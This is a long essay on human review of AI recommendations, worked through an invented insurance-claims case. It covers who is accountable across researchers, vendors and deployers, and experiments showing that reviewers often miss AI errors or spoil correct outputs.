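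Confidence scores are an attractive trigger for human review because they let a company focus its adjusters on doubtful cases, but they miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. In the storm case, the model misread a date. A model that reads "3 March" as "8 March" may still report high confidence, in which case it would refuse the claim and no adjuster would see the file. Running a second model might reveal the mistake, since the two would disagree about the date. But if both models misread the same smudged scan in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer. The company would still have to check some confident recommendations at random to learn how many are wrong.

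The customer-support case has the most detail about who can change what in the system. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) draws on the diaries of two engineers who built a chatbot for a software company, and on interviews with eight AI experts. The first prototype looked up answers in the product manuals, but its replies often differed from what support staff did in practice, so the team redesigned it around procedures written by people. The team also gave support staff a web page where they could update topics, record questions the chatbot had failed to resolve and look for gaps in its coverage.

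A support worker who notices a wrong procedure can change it for everyone who asks later, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. The insurer's adjuster can correct only one letter at a time. Systemic oversight does not help a customer who has already followed the wrong instructions, so it can supplement checks on individual answers but not replace them.

The team continuously measured how well the chatbot classified questions and ranked possible topics, and linked the results to whether it followed procedures and resolved problems accurately. These figures measure how often the chatbot makes mistakes, but not how often the staff notice them.

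It was less settled who had the last word. Suksakul and colleagues found that people negotiated authority as they went along, depending on their expertise, the task and their confidence in the output, and often beyond their formal roles. That can work well in a small team, where everyone knows whom to ask. After a serious error it becomes a problem, because several people may reasonably say that the decision was someone else's. (The two engineers were writing about their own system. They checked each other's entries and a third researcher verified them, but a diary by the support staff might have read differently.)

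### Documents that assign the duty

Some documents also state who is responsible. In *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models Responsibly in Applied Analytics*, a 2026 editorial for the INFORMS Journal on Applied Analytics, Segev Wasserkrug of IBM Research writes that when a paper uses language models to support decisions, the journal now expects its authors to validate the model's outputs, be open about the model's shortcomings and address accountability. The journal had received a growing number of submissions in which users acted on a model's recommendations, often without involving an analytics expert. The editorial defines accountability as "the responsibility of the decision maker in interpreting and acting upon model-generated recommendations".

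Taken alone, that definition would create a moral crumple zone. According to the editorial, users have difficulty understanding why a model produced an output, and the model's explanations can sound authoritative even when fundamentally flawed. A decision maker who relies on the model therefore lacks some of the knowledge that responsibility requires, even if a journal clearly assigns them that responsibility. The other two demands, validation and openness, partly answer this objection because they would provide some of the missing knowledge. But methods of validating language models are in their infancy, according to the editorial, so it is less clear how to fulfil the duty than what the duty is.

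It is also uncertain who the decision maker is. At the insurer it could be the adjuster who signs the letter or the head of claims who chose to use the model. The concern in the editorial is the loss of a third person, the analyst, who understands models and could question the recommendation before anyone acts on it. An adjuster knows about roofs and storms but may not know that a model can present a wrong date as certain. An insurer that replaced its analysts with a chatbot and kept its adjusters would still have a human in the loop, but it would lose the analyst's check on the recommendation.

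Companies that sell access to models also pass the duty on to their customers. Many customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. According to Strauss and colleagues, many of the safeguards in a company's own app may be missing from the API, and safety explicitly becomes the responsibility of "the developer", meaning the customer who builds a product on the model. An insurer that builds a claims tool this way would be called a developer in the model company's documents but a deployer in most discussions of oversight. Model companies offer these customers guidance on safeguards, but Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many follow it or how well.

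They make a similar complaint about system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and risks. They write that companies acknowledge in these documents that a model may be able to persuade people, but offer no corresponding safeguards. They also object that companies, when they disclose risks at all, focus almost entirely on malicious use. Authors at NeurIPS 2021 also tended to focus on malicious use.

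General frameworks for managing AI do not define the overseer's powers. Suksakul and colleagues examined the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It provides for expert feedback and appeals against a system's output, but it is deliberately not a checklist and does not settle who decides what at each stage. Suksakul and colleagues also find that guides to running machine learning systems, such as Google's, provide for people to review and approve models but typically do not specify who may override an output and on what evidence. A company could follow this advice and still leave its adjusters unsure whether they may override the model's output.

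Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, want researchers to ask much earlier, before any technical work, whether the model should assist people or replace them, and if it assists them, whether it should require a person to intervene. They also advise each team to record who is responsible for documenting the system's ethical effects, and they assume that people who build AI have considerable influence over its effects on society. Asking early is sensible because a team can still decide that the adjuster will see the weather record before the design is fixed. An author who adds a sentence about review shortly before a conference deadline can only describe the existing screen.

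### What developers and deployers control

Suppose the insurer had bought its claims model from a software vendor. The vendor has a reasonable case for leaving oversight to the insurer, because it cannot control whether review is effective. It does not know how many claims arrive after a storm, how experienced the adjusters are or what a policy covers, and it cannot hire staff for the insurer or lower a quota. A language model's behaviour also varies with the customer's instructions and data, as Strauss and colleagues point out, so a test in the vendor's laboratory may not predict the error rate on the insurer's files.

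The insurer could reply that its adjusters can only use the information the software gives them. If the screen shows "refuse" and a one-page summary, they have to search the file for the date that led to the refusal, but they could check it in seconds if the screen showed the date beside the scanned letter it came from. The vendor designed that screen and may also know from other customers which errors the model tends to make.

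Each of the six questions about human review therefore has two parts.

| Question | What the insurer controls | What the vendor controls |
|---|---|---|
| What does the overseer see? | Which files and databases staff can open | Whether the screen shows the evidence for a recommendation |
| How much time do they have? | Quotas and staffing | How long it takes to trace a recommendation to its source |
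| What may they change? | Whether an override needs a report or consent | Whether the software allows overrides and uses corrections |
| What independent information do they hold? | Access to weather records and inspections | Whether staff can record a view before seeing the recommendation |
| How often do they catch errors? | Planted errors and audits of real files | Logs, and knowledge of errors found elsewhere |
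| Who answers for a miss? | Which manager is accountable to claimants | What the contract promises, and notice of changes to the model |

The last row matters because the vendor may update the model without telling anyone. Suppose such an update raises the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to 8%. The adjusters still catch half of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the good recommendations, but there are now 800 errors a month instead of 500, so wrong final decisions rise from 345 a month to 492. The insurer will not notice the rise unless it keeps auditing, though a short notice from the vendor could have warned it.

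The disagreement therefore depends largely on what a deployer can find out for itself. A large insurer can plant errors, audit files and refuse to buy software that doesn't show its evidence. A small insurer may lack the staff and bargaining power to do this, which would make the vendor's reply that customers control oversight much weaker. Even when a contract makes an insurer of either size responsible for review, its adjusters still lack any information the vendor has withheld.

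Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access to some of this information. Companies with high-risk systems would share privacy-protected records of what their systems do, with more detail for accredited auditors than for academics, and would get legal protection for taking part. These records would help with the fifth question only if they included the overseer's decisions as well as the model's. An auditor with a log of 10,000 recommendations can see what the model did, but also needs to know which ones an adjuster opened, for how long, and what the final letter said.

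### The insurer's statement, rewritten

The insurer's original ethics statement had one sentence about review: a trained adjuster makes the final decision. Suppose the company has since adopted the improvements discussed in "Arguments about when an overseer is responsible" and tested them. Its researchers could then write:

> The model recommends whether to approve or refuse about 10,000 claims a month, and about 500 of its recommendations are wrong. A screening tool selects the 2,000 riskiest claims for an adjuster to review, and the company sends the other 8,000 decisions without human review. For each selected claim, the adjuster reads the customer's file and the weather record and notes a provisional decision before opening the recommendation. Adjusters have 25 minutes per claim and can overturn a recommendation without a report or a supervisor's consent. In a test with 200 planted errors,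 they caught 160 and wrongly overturned about 1% of correct recommendations. Senior staff decided 800 unreviewed claims from scratch and found 10 errors, which suggests about 100 a month. In total, about 200 final decisions a month are wrong. The head of claims is responsible for them, can suspend the model, and must explain a refusal to any claimant who asks.

The new version makes the company look worse in one way, because readers learn from it that four out of five claims never reach an adjuster. The old sentence would now be false for those claims, even though the new arrangement produces fewer wrong decisions than having an adjuster hurry through every file. Readers who judged the two statements by how reassuring they sound would prefer the system that makes more wrong decisions.

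A careful author would mention two sources of uncertainty. Ten errors in 800 files are compatible with about 50 to 180 errors a month among the unreviewed claims, and the planted errors may have been easier to spot than real ones. At 25 minutes per file, the audit took about 330 hours, or roughly a month of work for two people.

Length is a weak objection, since the statement is only slightly longer than the median at NeurIPS 2020 and would fit in the extra space that ACL allows. Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because a lawyer for the insurer may not want it to publish that it wrongly decides 200 claims a month, a figure that a claimant could quote in court. The section "What industry researchers say about their own responsibility" discusses such pressures. The company could leave out the number of claims and publish the adjusters' working conditions and catch rate, from which another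 insurer could still learn how the review works.

If nobody has measured how many errors reviewers catch, the researchers can say so without collecting new data: "An adjuster reviews each claim for about five minutes, and we have not tested how many errors this catches." Another insurer that wanted to copy the system would know it had to run the test itself.

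## What industry researchers say about their own responsibility

An author who writes only that an adjuster reviews each claim may not know how the adjusters work. Or the author may know, but consider it the claims department's business or expect a manager to object to more detail. Published statements can't show which is true, but interviews give some idea because researchers can explain what they left out and why.

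In the summer of 2023, Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers who publish in peer-reviewed venues and have experience of company laboratories. They represented 12 companies, ten of which had at least 25,000 employees. Four factors affected whether and how the researchers dealt with the possible harms of their work: their relationship with product teams, company cultures that favour innovation and speed, misconceptions about societal impact, and a lack of processes to help them.

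### From the research team to the product team

A product team turns research into something customers use. Many of the researchers concluded that this team, and not they themselves, should answer for harm. Their reasoning had four steps:

1. Research affects society only through products. Six researchers said their work would have limited impact unless their company built it into a product or service. Another, who worked on faster computer graphics, saw no need to think about society because the results were tools for other researchers.
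2. Researchers often do not know when, where or how a product team will use their work. One, who worked on making mobile apps accessible, said that non-disclosure agreements between teams kept them from learning whether anyone would adopt it at all.
3. They lose control once they hand the work over. One said that product teams could then do whatever they wanted and marketing could present the results however it liked. Another wished to attend early meetings, to point out uses that might cause harm.
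4. The product team should therefore deal with the harm. Seven of the 25 took this view. One said it "would be unfair to expect us to mitigate harms" when product staff were the ones misusing the research.

Deng and colleagues pieced this reasoning together from different interviews, but at least two people expressed three of the four steps.

One benefit of the belief that impact comes through products was that researchers thought harder about harm when they knew a product would include their work. Even then, they tended to consider existing customers and overlook everyone else. For example, a software vendor's researchers would consider the insurer that buys their claims model but overlook the people who file claims.

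An ethics statement may also reach the product team too late. One researcher worked on AI models for a system that describes images. Before the researcher published a paper explaining the models' limitations, the product team had already built the work into new features to meet a quarterly goal. The researcher said that product teams generally do not read the papers anyway, and that compliance rules or performance targets would influence them more.

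### Pressure to move fast and keep quiet

Some researchers raised concerns. One team had developed a computer vision algorithm that treated gender as binary. They wanted to address this before releasing it, but felt pressure from a product manager to release it quickly. At another company, a development team put facial recognition into tools for employees and disregarded the research group's guidelines. A researcher in the group said the developers "can basically ignore us" because they reported to a manager outside research.

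Others kept their concerns to themselves. One said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged them and their colleagues from discussing negative effects with managers. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software had thought about how people, especially those under 18, might misuse it, but said nothing because "I don't want to be a buzz killer". Papers may therefore omit harms that their authors thought of but were afraid to mention.

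Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies, and all 16 named fear of bad press as a major reason companies work on responsible AI. The same fear can stop a company from talking about that work. One practitioner's employer preferred not to publicize its efforts in case critics found them inadequate. Another practitioner pointed out that even a weak lawsuit could reach the discovery phase, when the parties must hand over documents, and reveal embarrassing facts.

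This gives the insurer another reason not to publish its number of wrong decisions, since the figure might prompt a lawsuit in which the company had to produce the audit behind it. That risk is real, but it is not a reason to withhold the figure from the insurer's own adjusters and software team.

### What researchers take societal impact to mean

All but two of the 25 researchers interviewed by Deng and colleagues confused the later effects of research on society with research integrity or the protection of people who take part in studies, including some senior researchers and some who worked on responsible AI. When asked how their team had assessed societal impact, one researcher described protecting participants' privacy, and recognised the difference only after the interviewers explained it. This confusion may explain some of the ethics statements in language research that list data licences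 and annotators' pay but no effects on anyone else.

A few researchers thought regulation made an assessment unnecessary. One, who worked on virtual and augmented reality at a financial technology company, said security engineers would stop malicious users and lawyers would handle disputes, so a research scientist's job was simply to innovate. This researcher at first mentioned only malicious misuse, but later identified accidental misuses too and agreed that assessing them was worthwhile.

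Companies also did more to help researchers identify benefits than harms. One team held scheduled brainstorming sessions on the positive impact of its projects and often wrote up the results, but discussed harms only in spontaneous conversations. Sixteen of the 25 researchers said they started thinking about a conference's impact statement only near the paper deadline.

### A template for assessing impact

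Deng and colleagues then designed a form to help, the Societal Impact Assessment template. They revised it through seven versions with the same 25 researchers and 16 experts on impact assessment and responsible computing. Six of the experts worked in companies, five in universities and five in civil society.

The final version has 16 questions in four sections. Researchers describe the project, then its intended uses, then the people it might affect and how. They consider possible harms from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and intended use. The refused storm claim is an example of harm from intended use, which is easy to overlook. In the last section, researchers judge how likely and how serious each harm is and plan what to do about it. If they can't carry out a mitigation themselves, they consider how to encourage others to do it.

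One expert wanted a stricter rule that would let researchers pass a mitigation on to someone else only if they stated who was responsible for it. At the insurer, "a trained adjuster" would arguably satisfy this rule. A further requirement, that the person named has agreed to do the job and has the means to do it, would be harder to meet. Deng and colleagues do not mention a space for the name in their description of the final version.

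Another expert said that the quality of assessments in their organisation improved drastically once researchers learned that managers and some executives would read them. This is encouraging, but a junior researcher who is afraid to disappoint a manager might write less frankly as a result.

Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tested the template by each filling it in for a current project over one week. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, then rated it from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strong agreement.

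| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It helped me identify people my research might affect | 4.40 |
| It could help me draft an impact statement for a paper | 4.40 |
| It helped me identify negative impacts | 4.07 |
| It helped me prepare mitigations | 3.67 |
| I would use it again | 3.53 |
| It helped me overcome practical challenges | 3.47 |

The interns thought the template was better for noticing and describing harms than for addressing them, though with only 15 people some of these differences could be due to chance. All 15 would recommend it, but only seven agreed they would use it again, mainly because it was long and did not suit every field. The most promising result came from an intern who had assumed that the technology they were developing for blind people could do no harm. After finding some unintended consequences, the intern planned to change the design.

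The trial had no comparison group, and Deng and colleagues did not analyse the completed forms, because doing so would have revealed unpublished research. It is therefore unclear whether the interns identified the most important harms or would have found them without the form. Deng and colleagues would have preferred to recruit full-time researchers, but some feared that others would take their ideas, and many hesitated to commit the time. Relying on interns matters because they may have little experience of handing work to a product team.

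The template also cannot change that handover by itself. Researchers do not find out where the company will use their work, or get into the product team's meetings, by filling it in. But it could help product and compliance staff understand the project, since researchers have to describe it in language those staff can follow. For example, an insurer's software team could learn that the model sometimes misreads dates if it received the description before designing the adjusters' screen.

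### Academics and engineers

Many academics also pass responsibility to others, although they have no product team to rely on. In *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. All 20 thought researchers should consider such consequences throughout a project, and 18 had experienced some themselves. Yet none considered them proactively, and four said they spent no time on them.

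Do and colleagues found that the academics in their study relied on other people to think about consequences, expected the institutional review board to catch problems, equated good intentions with low risk, or doubted that their work would have much effect. A language researcher said that anyone wanting to produce fake news on a large scale probably would not use their group's model. Another researcher released a demonstration expecting few people to try it, but received more than a million inputs designed to make it fail.

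Academics also pass responsibility on, even though they usually have more say over what they study and whether they release the code. This makes the industry researchers' explanation less convincing, because secretive product teams cannot be the only reason researchers do it. Both groups are short of time, with academics hurrying to publish and companies hurrying to launch.

Another explanation is the way engineers build software. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. Because nobody could keep every detail of a large system in mind, engineers divide it into modules, self-contained parts that someone can work on without knowing the details of the rest. Widder and Nafus argue that working this way also teaches engineers to treat the people who use or are affected by a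 system as details outside their own module.

The engineers they interviewed acknowledged harms but almost always thought that someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with them. One compared their work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then uses for gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Working closer to the customer did not necessarily change this. A technical lead who built virtual reality services for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

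Some researchers wanted to know less about how their work was used, but one engineer wished their employer would tell them where their software was used and for what purpose. Another team used its limited control to make misuse harder. It provided tools for detecting whether an image contained a face, but removed parts that would have made it too easy to identify the person. A determined customer could still train a model to do that, but it would take more work.

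### Whom practitioners hold responsible

Practitioners often assign responsibility to someone other than themselves. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers felt committed to preventing harm but placed the main responsibility on users. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) spoke to 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Most worked in IT security, data analysis or business roles, and none were machine learning engineers. Three saw the AI provider or product developer as accountable. Three mentioned AI councils or steering committees, which would bring managers into the decisions. The most common view was that responsibility remained unsettled, and ten wanted it defined more clearly. Ten also said they had to trust blindly that outside suppliers followed the rules.

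Some developers hold themselves responsible. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), one developer first said that no specific group was responsible for bias, but then added that only developers who knew how the data had been processed could remove it. Like the industry researchers, this developer judged responsibility by who knows enough to act, but reached the opposite conclusion.

A larger group agrees with that developer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. The median expert held developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of them. The median expert rated users at most moderately responsible. The ratings cover broad categories of risk, so they do not settle how an insurer should divide responsibility among its researchers, software team and adjusters.

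### How far to trust the interviews

Most of what is known about these practices comes from people describing their own work. Of the 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two ran controlled experiments. More than 120 of the papers mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. That is a lot of agreement, but it is agreement among studies that mostly share the same weaknesses. (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan are also among the review's nine authors, so it is not an entirely independent check on their interviews.)

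One weakness is that Deng and colleagues relied on volunteers, whom they recruited through personal contacts, company email lists and referrals from earlier participants. People who agree to discuss the harms of their work for an hour probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do, so the typical researcher may think about it even less. But people with a grievance against a product team also have a reason to volunteer, which would make relations look worse than they are. Even if the 25 participants were a random sample, the 16 who leave the impact statement until late would be consistent with anywhere from about 45% to 80% of all industry researchers doing so. Seven participants said that product teams should deal with harm, but some of the other 18 may agree and simply not have raised the point.

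The other weakness is that the evidence is self-reported, which matters more for some claims than for others. There is little reason to doubt the researcher who admitted keeping quiet about face-swapping, because the admission is unflattering. The claim that product teams withhold information is more convenient for the people making it. Deng and colleagues did not interview the product teams on the same projects, who might have said that they invited the researchers to meetings and the researchers did not attend. Comparing both accounts with emails and meeting records would help to show which is accurate.

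The interviews are also three years old. According to the review, practitioners have since become more aware of responsible AI, and more companies have created dedicated roles for it. But few of the 161 studies deal with generative AI, and the reviewers call for research inside frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear how well the four steps describe the laboratories that now build the most capable models.

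### Whether not knowing is an excuse

If the researchers' account is accurate, they have a partial excuse, because they lacked some of the control and knowledge that fair blame requires. Suppose the insurer's researchers know that the model misreads dates on smudged scans, and the software team knows that adjusters will see only a one-page summary, but a confidentiality rule keeps the researchers from learning about the summary. The researchers are then not to blame for its design, and they could not have predicted that an adjuster would have no easy way to check the date.

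But they did know about the smudged scans and could have told the software team. Even a researcher who does not know how a company will use a model can explain its failures before the paper comes out. Ignorance is also no excuse if the researcher chose it. A researcher who asked about the product and got no answer has a better defence than one who never asked or was glad not to know.

Fully excusing the researchers would not make the software team responsible, because that team has its own excuse: it did not know about the smudged scans. If it relies on the adjuster to catch errors, as the ethics statement does, the duty falls to the person who knows least about the model. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes this problem of many hands within a company. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) says a similar process between companies creates a "nobody's fault" environment.

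The insurer cannot use its researchers' excuse, because it had both facts and made the rule that kept them apart. It could object that a company knows only what its employees know, and that no employee knew both facts. Any good reasons it had for secrecy, such as protecting an unannounced product, would justify limiting how many people knew both facts, but not keeping everyone from knowing them. The insurer could have given one person access to both teams and the authority to delay the launch.

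Many people seem to judge ignorance of this kind harshly. In experiments described in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a developer who had skipped evaluations of an AI system much as they judged one who had ignored the results for profit. The scenarios also differed in how independently the AI acted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct. A practical argument for judging such ignorance harshly is that if ignorance always excused a company, the company would benefit from learning as little as possible.

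The excuse is stronger when the companies are separate, because an insurer that buys its model cannot order the vendor to reveal what it knows. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that suppliers may not pass on what they know about risks, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality. It proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with the regulated user of the system still primarily responsible. By that standard, a vendor that knew about the smudged scans and said nothing would share responsibility for the refused storm claim. The insurer's share would depend partly on whether it asked about the model's known errors before buying it.

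## Experiments on catching errors and assigning blame

Researchers, software teams and vendors who leave errors to a human overseer assume that the overseer will catch them. Experimenters can test this because they know which outputs are wrong, so they can count how many errors people catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. Other experiments test whom people blame for the errors that get through.

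### How good an overseer has to be

The earlier calculation for the insurer's adjusters works for any system. If a model handles *N* cases and gets a share *e* of them wrong, and the overseer again catches a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs, the number of wrong final decisions is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) + *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f*.

At a 5% error rate, 500 of the insurer's 10,000 claims get a wrong recommendation. If hurried adjusters catch 30% of these errors and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct recommendations (both rates are invented), they miss 350 errors and introduce 190. That makes 540 wrong decisions, 40 more than with no review. The adjusters would have to catch 38% of the errors to break even.

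The break-even catch rate is *f* × (1 − *e*) / *e*, so it rises as the model improves.

| Model's error rate | Break-even catch rate if adjusters spoil 1% of correct outputs | If they spoil 2% | If they spoil 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| 5% | 19% | 38% | 57% |
| 2% | 49% | 98% | Impossible |

If the insurer buys a model that is wrong on only 2% of claims and keeps the same adjusters, the adjusters will have to catch nearly every error to be of any use. A company that upgrades its model therefore has to retest its human review, even if the reviewers work as before.

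Review can help claimants even when it increases the total number of errors. Suppose the 150 errors that the adjusters catch each month are all wrong refusals, and the 190 they introduce are all payments the insurer did not owe. Review then adds 40 errors a month, but 150 people get money they were entitled to. An insurer might reasonably accept this result, provided it says that the purpose of the review is to get claimants the money they are owed.

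### Better than a person, or better than the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

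People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

In one of the experiments, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer were right 69% of the time, which was 14 points better than people alone but four points worse than the AI alone.

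If the law requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is between people with and without AI, and 69% with AI is a clear improvement on 55% without it. But an author who offers human review as a way to mitigate a model's errors is claiming that decisions are better with the reviewer than with the model alone, which would be false for the hotel reviews.

In the same experiment, people also classified pictures of birds. They were more accurate than the AI (81% against 73%), and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern across their whole collection. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and did worse than the AI when the AI alone was better (*g* = −0.54). They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this. The pattern counts against the kind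 of oversight that Green criticised, in which staff check an algorithm that predicts better than they do.

The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did somewhat better than either alone (*g* = 0.19). The estimate for creation tasks is based on only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. For an adjuster, AI may therefore be more useful for drafting the letter that explains a refusal, which is a creation task, than for deciding whether to approve the claim.

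These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. The results varied enormously, and the participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors. Most of the experiments are also older than the language models people now use.

Newer trials with physicians suggest the same conclusion, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, physicians diagnosed better with AI, whether it gave a first or a second opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the later trials.

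An overseer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards of effective oversight: the human taking over when the system fails, the human detecting its errors, and the human and system achieving better results together than either could alone. The negative average in the meta-analysis concerns only the third. An insurer whose model stops working during a storm would benefit from having people who can still decide claims, though it could keep them without having them sign every letter.

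### Physicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

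The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from being misled by flawed advice. Those who received it scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but some of it may come from a lack of good advice. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, while the other physicians had flawed advice on three of them. Even a physician who recognised and ignored every error might therefore have scored lower. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

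*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* comes closer to doing so, because its participants first answered each question alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them to support its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

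The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of them improved. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

However, the published counts imply that CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians did much better with CORA than alone, but worse than if they had copied its answers. The counts also give the two rates in the formula. CORA was wrong in 92 cases, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, or 10%, mostly because they stuck to a mistake of their own.

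If the insurer's adjusters had those two rates, they would raise the number of wrong decisions from 500 a month to about 1,320. This shows that the invented case's 30% catch rate is not unfairly low, and that its 2% rate of changing correct recommendations to wrong ones may be generous to the adjusters. It isn't a forecast, because hard dermatology questions are not insurance claims and an adjuster may know far more about roofs than the model does.

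Whether physicians trusted CORA's answer or their own was strongly linked to whether they thought its citations supported it. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported CORA kept theirs in 8 of 23. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supportive citation and on 66% of the others, so trusting such a citation is usually sensible, but a wrong answer can also come with a convincing source.

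Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive citations, so these figures do not prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The numbers are also small.

### Why some studies report very small risks

Other researchers report much lower rates of harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists lost accuracy by adopting wrong AI advice in 12 observations, or 0.2% of those made with AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimating the share of tumour cells in samples abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%.

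Much of the difference may come from the choice of denominator. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, wrong advice led physicians to give up a right answer 17 times. That is 2% of all their decisions, but 35% of the 48 decisions in which it could have happened. The 0.2% and the 7% are also shares of all assessments, so they depend on both how often the AI was wrong and how easily people gave in to it. A patient may care most about the share of all decisions, but judging whether the reviewer is a safeguard requires the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches.

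The tumour-cell experiment also put some experts under time pressure. They gave in to wrong advice about as often as the others, but their estimates ended up further from the truth. The insurer's adjusters, who have five minutes per file, might likewise make bigger mistakes rather than more of them.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

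People who could notice an error may still not bother to correct it. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. An insurer that requires a written report for each override adds the same kind of effort.

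### Overseers who reject the wrong advice

Oversight can fail in ways other than automation bias. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's research centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

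Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well. A third of them decided alone, a third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

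The warning made no visible difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following it.

This weak influence still changed the pattern of choices. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

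These overseers had a low catch rate and often made good recommendations worse. A high override rate is therefore not evidence of careful review. If the insurer reported that its adjusters change one recommendation in ten, a reader would still need to know whether those recommendations were wrong.

Thirteen participants later joined interviews and workshops. They said they represented their employer's point of view, and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. An adjuster seldom gets such feedback, since a claimant who does not appeal against a wrong refusal looks the same in the records as one who had no case. (The experiment used simple prediction models and an artificial task, so it says little about how often real recruiters discriminate. EU Policy Lab (2025), the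 Commission's own policy group, nevertheless concludes from it that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.)

### Approval fatigue and skill loss

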